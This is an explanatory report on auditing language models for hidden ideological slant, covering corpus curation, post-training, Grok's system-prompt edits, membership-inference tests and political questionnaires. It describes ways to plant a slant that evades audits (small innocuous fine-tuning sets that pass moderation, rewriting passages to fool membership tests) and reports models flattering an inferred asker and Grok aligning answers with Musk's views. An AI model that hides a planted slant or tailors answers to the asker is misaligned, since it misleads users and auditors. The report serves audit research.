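# Auditing AI Models for Hidden Ideological Bias and the Problem of Ground Truth

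## What would it mean for a model to have a hidden ideological slant?

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text to produce text of their own. People use them to look things up, including matters on which people disagree, such as what caused a war, whether a policy worked, or which side committed a crime. A company, a government or a data supplier can choose the text a model learns from so that its answers favour one ideology. In an audit for ideological bias, outsiders try to find out whether someone has done this. Governments have an interest in the result, and the United States has written neutrality into its rules for the AI that federal agencies buy. But simply asking a model about its politics may not reveal a slant. Auditors also need something to check the answers against, which is hard to find when the facts are in dispute.

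In an invented case, soldiers and striking miners exchange fire in the town of Tarn Hill in 1921, and thirty people die. An official inquiry finds that the miners fired first. Sixty years later, an archive releases the coroner's notes and letters by two of the soldiers, which suggest that the soldiers fired first, and historians have argued about it ever since. When someone asks a chatbot who fired first, it answers that the miners did and that the soldiers defended themselves.

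### Where ideology can enter

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the longest, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge corpus of text. The corpus for Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, held more than ten trillion tokens, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Whoever assembles the corpus can leave out the coroner's notes, or add a thousand articles that repeat the inquiry's finding. Curated data here means text that someone has selected, removed, rewritten or written to order with an ideological effect.

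Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Human reviewers or other models score its answers against written guidelines, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the guidelines class the soldiers' guilt as a fringe theory, the model will learn to leave it out. xAI told its human reviewers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation that CBS News summarised. Some evidence suggests that this stage matters more than the corpus for at least one kind of bias. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions on multiple-choice questions in three languages, and traced geopolitical bias to post-training.

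The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. Changing it requires no training, and xAI has changed Grok's often. In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped giving answers that named Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. By July, xAI had added an instruction for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

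The New York Times tested the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025 the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

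Many chatbots also search the web and read pages before they answer, a step known as retrieval. Their slant then depends partly on what they search for and which pages they rank highly. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's admission that when a user asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. A chatbot that relied on the regimental museum's website for information about Tarn Hill would have the same kind of problem, even if nobody had changed its training.

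### Slant, and when it is hidden

A model has a slant if its answers systematically lean towards one side. One wrong answer about the Tarn Hill strike is evidence of a slant only if the model's answers about other strikes lean the same way.

The slant can take four forms. The most obvious is falsehood, as when the model states that the soldiers' letters are forgeries. The second is omission, where the answer reports the inquiry accurately but leaves out the letters. The third is framing, where the answer presents both sides but says that the inquiry "established" what happened while activists "allege" otherwise. The fourth is uneven refusal or effort, which is visible only when responses to different requests are compared. For example, the model writes a polished essay defending the soldiers, but when another user asks for the miners' case, it refuses or writes three weak paragraphs. A fact-checker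 who goes through an answer sentence by sentence will catch the falsehood but can easily miss the other three.

Uneven treatment is common enough to measure. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and graded 14.5% of the pairs as asymmetric. The asymmetries were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, and they ran in the same direction for all the models. An auditor who only compares a model with its competitors could therefore miss a slant they all share.

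A slant is hidden if the developer has not disclosed it and neither ordinary use nor direct questions reveal it. Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's views was undisclosed but not hidden, because Grok 4 displays its reasoning steps in plain language and reporters could watch it happen, as in AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). Asking a model whether it is biased is a poor substitute for seeing its reasoning, since training and instructions also shape its answer. Publishing the instructions helps only partly. Even after xAI published Grok's system prompt, the prompt contained a note against showing it to users who asked, and the company could still alter answers from its own servers, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* pointed out.

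### What an auditor can see

An audit is a structured examination of a model by someone other than the team that built it. How much it can find depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan et al., 2024) sets out the usual distinction between black-box and white-box access. Black-box auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box auditors can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity, and can train the model further to see what behavior this brings out. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to the training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

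This third category matters a great deal for curated data because white-box access typically does not include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes. An auditor can have all of a model's weights and still not know what someone removed from its corpus. Outside researchers often have even less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes them as relying on black-box queries while internal teams may see everything, although the developers of some models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, release some details.

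*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. They show this only if the auditor queries the same system that the public uses. An auditor who tested xAI's business version of Grok in July 2025 would have reported no problems, but most Grok users never used that version.

Every audit also needs a reference to compare the model's answers with. It might be an official statistic, the majority view among historians, another model, or the same model's answer to a mirrored question. People call the reference "ground truth" when they treat it as correct. For Tarn Hill, an auditor might be tempted to use the inquiry's report, and would then fail to flag the one-sided answer.

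### Five models and one answer

Suppose now that four chatbots give the Tarn Hill answer, word for word, for different reasons.

- The suppressed model learned about the coroner's notes and the letters in pre-training, and post-training taught it not to bring them up. Some Chinese models handle events that their government censors in this way.
- The implanted model learned from a corpus to which somebody had added hundreds of articles and textbook pages, all stating that the miners fired first and that the letters are forgeries. It treats this as true.
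- The uninformed model never met the notes or the letters, because its corpus did not contain them.
- The accommodating model has all the evidence and gives most people a balanced account. This user began by mentioning a grandfather in the regiment, and the model moved towards the view it inferred the user to hold.

Reading the answers more closely can't distinguish the four models, because the texts are identical. Any grader who sees only the text, human or machine, has to give all four the same mark. An auditor must instead experiment on the models themselves, and a method that works on one reveals little about another.

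Accommodation is the easiest cause to expose. The auditor asks the question again without mentioning the grandfather, and then with a grandfather who was a miner. If the answer changes with the grandfather, the cause is accommodation, and the auditor needed only black-box access to find it. But a standard audit sends questions with no hint of who is asking, so it doesn't detect accommodation.

Auditors look for suppressed knowledge through elicitation, which is any method of getting a model to state information that its normal answers leave out. The auditor might ask who the Tarn Hill coroner was, put the question in another language, or have the model continue the archive's catalogue entry. With white-box access, the auditor can search the model's internal activity for traces of the letters or train the model to stop withholding their contents. If the model then states what the letters contain,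 it already had that information. A failure to elicit it is much weaker evidence, because the knowledge may be absent or the method may have been too weak.

That ambiguity makes the implanted and the uninformed model hard to tell apart, because neither contains a more accurate account that an auditor could elicit. An auditor could try pasting the coroner's notes into the conversation. The uninformed model has not been trained to reject them and should revise its answer, while the implanted model may dismiss them as part of the forgery. I don't expect this test to separate the two cleanly.

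A chatbot that defers to whatever document a user supplies will revise its answer in either case, which is accommodation again. Better evidence comes from the training data or from model diffing, which here means comparing the suspect model with a version from before the suspect training to find what differs. Even the full corpus may not show why the letters are missing. A curator may have removed them, or nobody may ever have digitised them, and the resulting model would be the same.

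In a second imagined town, Eskmoor, there was a shooting in the same summer, and the strike leader's diary, the soldiers' reports and a visiting journalist's account all agree that the miners fired first. A fifth chatbot, asked about Eskmoor, answers that the miners fired first and the soldiers defended themselves. This answer is as one-sided as the other four, but it is accurate. An audit that rewards balance would give it a lower score, and a developer who responded by giving the miners' side equal room would make the model worse. xAI allows for such cases in its guidance to reviewers, which according to CBS News is that Grok should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

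None of the tests above separates the accurate model from the implanted one. Both models keep their answer when the user changes, have nothing further to elicit, and internally treat the claim as true. Model diffing might show that a particular batch of training produced the belief, but training also produces true beliefs. The difference is in what happened in the two towns, which an auditor can learn only through a reference.

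Real disputes are messier than the Eskmoor case. In June 2025 a user of X asked Grok about political violence in America, and Grok replied that more of it had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Grok cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security, according to Gold's CNN article *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*. Musk called the answer "objectively false". The Times found that under the system prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer, citing a lack of "neutral statistics"; under a July prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents. To say which of these answers was slanted, an auditor has to decide whether to count incidents or deaths, and then choose a dataset.

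### The corpus that xAI said it would rewrite

Musk's response went beyond the system prompt. On 21 June 2025 he announced that xAI would use its next model, Grok 3.5 or perhaps 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in whatever was absent and taking out whatever was wrong. The company would then retrain on the result because, he said, models trained on "uncorrected data" contained too much garbage. VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* includes the full post. Developers rarely announce curation so openly. As Musk described it, the result would be the accurate model. False additions would make it the implanted model, and deleting sound evidence would make it the uninformed one. A slant that resulted from particular edits could still be hidden, because Musk disclosed only the plan and nobody outside the company would know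 which passages had changed.

Musk then asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". PolitiFact found replies claiming that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not known whether xAI used any of the replies. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told CNN that retraining from scratch to remove what Musk disliked would take a lot of time and money and almost certainly produce a worse model.

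Grok 4 came out on 9 July, less than three weeks after the post. That left little time to rewrite a corpus and pre-train a model on it, and Musk's wording suggested that Grok 4 would do the rewriting itself. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released the model without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted that xAI disclosed neither the model's training datasets nor its training methods.

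The closest public equivalent to a rewritten corpus is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. According to Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, Musk had explained that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, judge what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite it accordingly. This is the June plan on a smaller scale, and outsiders can inspect the result. *What did Elon change?* (2025) collected 99.8% of the articles to compare them with Wikipedia's. It is less clear whether Grokipedia was used to train Grok. Built In's *Elon Musk Just Released His Own ‘Anti-Woke’ Wikipedia* interprets Musk as implying that it would help to train Grok, but that does not establish that it did.

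xAI's own account of its data does not resolve the matter. The July 2026 summary for Grok 4.5 and the August update, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), issued under the company's new name, list web pages, X posts, licensed material, user data and synthetic text from the company's own models. Neither contains any mention of a rewritten corpus or of Grokipedia. Rewritten articles could fall under synthetic data, so the absence proves little. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026, and the addition that Musk has announced for its training is 25 years of SpaceX's company data, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

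Both summaries describe the training data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". A developer can disclose that much without giving away how it curates, as LawAI argues in a commentary on xAI's lawsuit against a Californian law that requires summaries of training data. For an auditor of slant, the "how" is the part that matters. xAI maintains that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in the words of the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California replies that the summaries help people to assess where a system's biases might come from. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI's appeal was still undecided on 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

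## How does the choice of training data shape a model's politics?

xAI's secrecy about its curation matters more if the choice of training text strongly affects how a model behaves. Researchers have tested this effect by training copies of the same model on different partisan texts.

### Training on partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers continued pre-training the models on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit forums. They filtered out hateful posts. They then gave each model the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, both running from −10 to 10.

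Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and neither more data nor more passes through it pushed the scores to the extremes.

The partisan training also changed how the models detected misinformation. Feng and colleagues used identical data to train each partisan version of RoBERTa to recognise false political claims. The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with misinformation from outlets such as CNN, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. Both right-leaning versions accepted a false passage about Donald Trump's claim of record crime, while both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about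 water bills in Flint. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed almost all of this, because every version scored between 86% and 89%.

A change in a questionnaire score is weak evidence by itself, because almost any further training can cause one. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specific dataset, moved scores regardless of the dataset's content. Llama 3's social score shifted significantly on every control task but on only three quarters of the tasks whose content was supposed to matter. Feng and colleagues' result holds up fairly well against this objection, since opposite corpora mostly moved the same model in opposite directions, which a general side effect of training wouldn't do.

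### What ordinary corpora contain

Few developers train on a deliberately partisan collection, so it helps to know what politics an ordinary corpus contains. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) studied the training data of three model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora are public and do not overlap. The study took large random samples, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both centrist and non-political text.

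| Corpus | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
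| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

These counts probably understate the left-leaning share. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifier correctly identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, and it often classified the rest as neutral.

A ratio of 1.77 is hard to interpret because there is no agreement on what it should be. The labels record which side a document supports, and a document that supports a side can still be accurate. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the composition of training data so that others can trace a model's behavior back to it, but they do not argue for equal shares from each side.

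They then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus has a stance of (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give a stance of 0.5. To score the models comparably, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, under varied wordings. The average correlation between corpus and model was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pythia's was lower, at 0.66, and not statistically significant, because so many of its answers were invalid.

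These correlations are weaker evidence of causation than they look. Each rests on eight data points, and the pre-training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues themselves describe the link as an association.

The similarity between the corpora may be more useful to an auditor. Their developers filtered them differently, yet all the corpora lean in the same direction on each of the eight issues. Routine filtering for quality does not seem to reverse a corpus's politics, so an auditor would have good reason to investigate a new corpus that broke the pattern.

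### Pre-training or post-training?

The evidence for post-training's influence comes from *It's the humans, not the data*. Its test describes an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asks the model which country acted more justifiably. The test also swaps the countries' names and asks which acted *less* justifiably, so that a habit of choosing the first answer cancels out. The paper measures each preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, so zero means no preference.

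The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Its preference extended to invented countries, where it rated "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. Instructing it to answer neutrally weakened the preference but did not remove it.

Post-training moved six of the seven model families in the direction that the developer's home country would suggest, but with only seven families this could be chance (*p* = 0.125). Qwen is the extreme case, and the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

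The two papers conflict over base models. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, and that the correlation with the training data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 in the first stage of post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* found that six of the seven base models were close to neutral.

The papers do not conflict over whether post-training matters. OLMo 3's post-training data has the most lopsided ratios in the table, and its example answers take a stronger stance than the pre-training corpora on five of the eight issues. The title's contrast between humans and data is also somewhat misleading, since much of post-training is training on text that people chose or commissioned. The papers also covered different questions, and a corpus might contain a clear majority view on welfare but none on whether Indonesia or Canada is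 more likely to be in the right.

Part of the conflict may come from how badly base models answer questions. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to five base models. The models scored near the centre, but so did a simulated test-taker that answered at random, and 42% of the models' responses were invalid. Rozado called the result inconclusive.

A year later, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, also compared the models' wording with speeches in the US Congress, graded their policy recommendations and measured their sentiment towards public figures. Base models leaned mildly left on all three measures, in the same direction as chat models, and only the questionnaires placed base models in the centre.

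*It's the humans, not the data* acknowledges that base models may hold preferences that its test does not reveal. Still, Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on the two permitted answers and showed no preference between them. The most plausible reading is that pre-training supplies the associations and post-training affects how strongly and on which subjects the assistant expresses them. Confirming this would require varying the pre-training corpus while keeping post-training fixed.

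### The same articles, rewritten

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the text. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Wikipedia versions of 52,304 articles and another on the versions in Grokipedia, xAI's rewritten encyclopedia. Simulated users with different politics then argued with each copy over five turns, while other models judged whether the copy accepted the user's argument.

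After training on Wikipedia articles, Qwen3-8B accepted arguments from left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from right-leaning users. After training on Grokipedia articles on the same topics, it accepted left-leaning users' arguments 1.2 points less often. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with the Wikipedia articles and 0.1 with the Grokipedia articles. Because the topics were the same, the difference must come from the articles' content and wording. The experiment trained existing models further, and a rewritten corpus may affect a model trained from scratch differently.

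The Grokipedia copies also treated the two sides more evenly. An auditor who judged models by even treatment would prefer them, although the evenness came from a politically different set of texts. Even treatment is therefore poor evidence that nobody chose the data for its politics.

### How little text it takes

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can shift a model's results on political tests. In a 2024 paper, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets from left-leaning magazines, books and synthetic answers to make "LeftWingGPT", and on about 32,000 right-leaning snippets to make "RightWingGPT". Each set had roughly seven million tokens, less than a millionth the size of Grok 4.5's corpus. Both models moved to the intended side on the tests.

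Training a model on slanted text about one subject can also shift its politics on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were in dry academic prose, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks for fine-tuning data. The researchers also reviewed them to make sure they were factually defensible. Each resulting model shifted in the direction of its training answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste.

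On topics outside economics, the model shifted by an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left, depending on the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, shifted the model 0.15 to the left. Even economics answers meant to be balanced moved the model to the right.

The shift was smaller in some other tests. Gemma 3, a smaller open model, moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an outside benchmark based on opinion surveys, GPT-4.1's score changed by a few hundredths. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also reduced the shift. The left-leaning model kept about half of it, and the right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only two of ten categories.

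This slant is hard for an auditor to detect because it lies in the selection of examples, and no single example is wrong. A fact-checker could approve all 200 economics answers. Someone screening the dataset for planted examples would have the same trouble, and nothing in the data would suggest testing the model on criminal justice.

### What developers disclose

Ceron and colleagues could do their work only because the developers had released the data. For most commercial models, an auditor has to rely on a summary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one, using a template from the European Commission. Developers must list the main datasets, the kinds of data and, for text collected from the web, the largest domains by volume (the top 10%, with a lower threshold for small companies).

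A list of the domains in the training data might reveal a crude choice of sources, such as collecting text from one party's newspapers and not the other's. It does not show which pages a filter dropped or which passages somebody rewrote, and a general description of the fine-tuning data would not reveal that it included 200 answers about economics. California's law requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, and why, but a developer can answer that in a phrase.

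### Testing for a particular document

An auditor without access to the training corpus can still test whether a given document was in it. These tests are called membership inference and work because a model tends to predict text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. People usually use them to settle copyright and privacy questions.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, split a document into chunks and obtain the probability the model gave each successive token. From these probabilities they calculate several measures of each chunk's predictability, and combine them using weights learned from documents already known to be in or out of the training data. They then combine the chunk scores so that a few highly recognisable passages can raise the score of the whole document.

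Finally, they compare that score with the scores of documents that were certainly not in the training data. If *k* out of *n* comparison documents score at least as high, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). For example, if none of 99 comparison documents scores as high, the *p*-value is 0.01.

The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show, but does not need its weights. To test fine-tuning data, the auditor also needs access to the model from before the fine-tuning. The comparison documents must resemble the suspect ones, since a difference in topic, period or source can change the scores by itself. To test the soldiers' letters from Tarn Hill, an auditor would want other soldiers' letters from the 1920s that were definitely not in the corpus.

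With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of documents not used in training, the test identified 23% of the scientific papers in Pythia's pre-training data. It did better on fine-tuning data, identifying 39% of a set of synthetic texts and 82% of a set of medical questions and answers. Niu and colleagues suggest this is because the models had gone through the fine-tuning data several times.

Testing many documents together works better. In groups of 100 scientific papers, half of them from the training data, the test almost always detected that some had been used, but it could identify fewer than a tenth of the ones that had.

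### Why removals leave less to find

If someone adds text to a corpus, an auditor might be able to obtain that text and test whether the model trained on it. Text that the developer repeated often to make the model believe it probably leaves a stronger trace. A positive result is evidence that the model trained on the text. Among scientific papers, the test flags 23% of those in the training data and 5% of the others, so a flag is 4.6 times as likely for a paper that the model trained on.

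An auditor investigating whether a document was removed has to look for a negative result, which is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The test fails to flag 95% of unused papers, but it also fails to flag 77% of used ones, so a negative result is only about 1.2 times as likely if the paper was absent. An auditor who got a negative result for the coroner's notes would learn almost nothing about whether the corpus contained them. Testing a group of documents would provide better evidence. If a hundred documents supporting the miners produced no signal, the corpus probably contained fewer than half of them, though this would not show that someone had removed the rest.

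Rewriting could make the test give a false result. Suppose a developer changes only the sentence about who fired first in a long article about Tarn Hill, then trains a model on the altered version. The auditor has the original, and the altered version exists only inside the company. Because most of the wording is the same, and the method is designed so that a few recognisable passages determine the score, the test may well indicate that the model trained on the original.

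With the finished corpus, an auditor could detect rewriting by reading the altered article, but could only partly detect removal. Random samples are too coarse to show how a corpus covers a single event. If a corpus of a billion documents contained 1,000 about Tarn Hill, a sample of 500,000 would include an average of 0.5 of them. A full search would find the documents that remain, but to know what had been removed, the auditor would need the collection as it stood before filtering or a record of what the filters rejected. Neither the EU's template nor California's law requires developers to publish these.

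## What do political questionnaires measure in a model?

The oldest and most common way to audit a model's politics is to give it a political test or opinion survey written for people, score the answers, and place the model on a scale. This is cheap, and auditors can do it without access to the training data or the model's internals. Studies of this kind have mostly placed chatbots left of centre, and people often cite them as evidence that developers built their own politics into the models.

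### Two instruments

The Political Compass Test, which Feng and colleagues gave to their partisan models, has statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test's website then calculates economic and social scores with an unpublished formula.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers and analysing the resulting scores. By this reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, on whether a free market needs limits on monopolies, affects neither. The statements that affect a respondent's political position include one about astrology.

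The centre of the scale is also hard to interpret. The test dates from 2001, and its zero point may not match the average voter in any country today. Random answers also average out near the centre, so Debevc and colleagues suspect that the smallest models they tested scored there because their answers barely depended on the statements, not because the models were moderate.

Opinion surveys offer a better reference, because they record how real people answered. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's long-running American Trends Panel survey. It compared the answers of nine models with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

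To measure how far apart two sets of answers are, they used the Wasserstein distance. It is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other, counting both how many answers move and how many options they move past. Suppose a survey asks how much the government should do about a problem, and the parties answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Nothing at all |
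|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A model always answers "a fair amount". To make the Democrats' answers match, 60% of them must move one step in one direction and 10% one step in the other, so the distance is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. For the Republicans, 10% and 30% must move one step and 40% must move two, so the distance is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.2. Dividing by three, the largest possible distance on a four-option question, gives 0.23 and 0.40, so the model is closer to the Democrats on this question. A measure that ignored the order of the options would treat "a fair amount" and "nothing at all" as equally far from "a great deal".

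Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human feedback had moved models' answers towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One OpenAI model gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. But the researchers advised developers not to aim for matching public opinion, since a model that reproduced the public's views exactly might not be desirable.

### Forced answers and changed wording

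The first serious challenge to these audits concerned how researchers got models to answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, and found that ten had pressed the models to pick one of the four options. When they gave the test to ten models without this pressure, four never gave a valid answer, and the model that answered most often still gave none for about a quarter of the statements. Of the invalid answers they sampled, 95% emphasised that the model could not express an opinion. Some of the prompts they then used to force a choice included the words "or I will lose my job".

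Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Mistral 7B scored −3.6 on the economic scale when the researchers asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 when they asked how it "perceives" the statement. For both models in this experiment, the two most distant results were further apart than Biden and Donald Trump were on the website's chart for the 2020 election. When the researchers let the models write a short text instead of choosing an option, about one answer in three changed from agreement to disagreement.

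The problem persists in newer models. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open ones under 300 combinations of settings, including wording, answer format and 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all shifted their scores noticeably.

The direction of the lean is therefore more reliable than its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass by citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across different tests. Comparisons between models may be even more reliable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites an analysis in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing explained less than 2%.

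### Changing only who is asking

Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to the interviewer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models do the same. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz, and more than 1,500 American Trends Panel questions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

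In the first round, the models saw only the questions. The second round used shorter tests and the 500 panel questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. In this round, Törnberg and Schimmel asked each question six times, once without an introduction and five times after a sentence about who was asking, while keeping the question and answer options the same. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

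When asked the questions with no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 divisive questions, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of items. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," that share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved just over halfway to the centre.

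A progressive Democrat had much less effect, raising the share to 85–93%. In Wasserstein distance, the average shift was 0.081 to the right for the conservative and 0.010 to the left for the progressive, a ratio of eight to one. The exact ratio is unreliable because the smaller shift is so close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the models on average moved no closer to the Democrats' answers. The asymmetry itself is reliable, since every model moved further for the conservative than for the progressive.

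To explain this, the researchers took the 30 most divisive questions and asked the models to say which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and Republicans' preferred answer 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. When the researchers asked the models to describe the unnamed asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

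Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models infer from the usual audit prompt that an academic is asking, assume that this person wants a left-leaning answer, and partly supply it. The score would then reflect the models' accommodation to the auditor as well as their own tendencies.

### Is the left lean a reaction to the auditor?

A simpler explanation, which fits most of the results equally well, is that the models lean left by default and adjust their answers to be polite to conservatives. A model whose answers already match Democrats' on three quarters of the questions has few answers to change for a progressive, regardless of where those answers come from.

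Törnberg and Schimmel's main argument against a fixed lean is that the models furthest to the left at baseline moved furthest to the right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They reason that a model with a fixed lean should have moved less. But a model that starts further left has further to go to reach a Republican's answers, so the pattern would appear whether or not the lean is fixed. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

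The 75% figure is ambiguous too. A pupil who thinks an answer is correct will assume that the teacher wants to hear it. Similarly, a model trained to treat the Democratic answer as correct might report that a researcher wants it, without adjusting to the researcher. The models' own descriptions of the unnamed asker suggest this, since they placed the asker at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

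Törnberg and Schimmel ran the most direct test, a small one, of whether the baseline lean came mainly from the model adapting its answers to an imagined academic. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree filling in a survey, or a student doing civics homework. If the explanation were right, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed much of the lean. On the same 30 questions, the retiree moved the answers 0.032 to the right and the ordinary American 0.035, while the conservative Republican moved them 0.469. The student made practically no difference.

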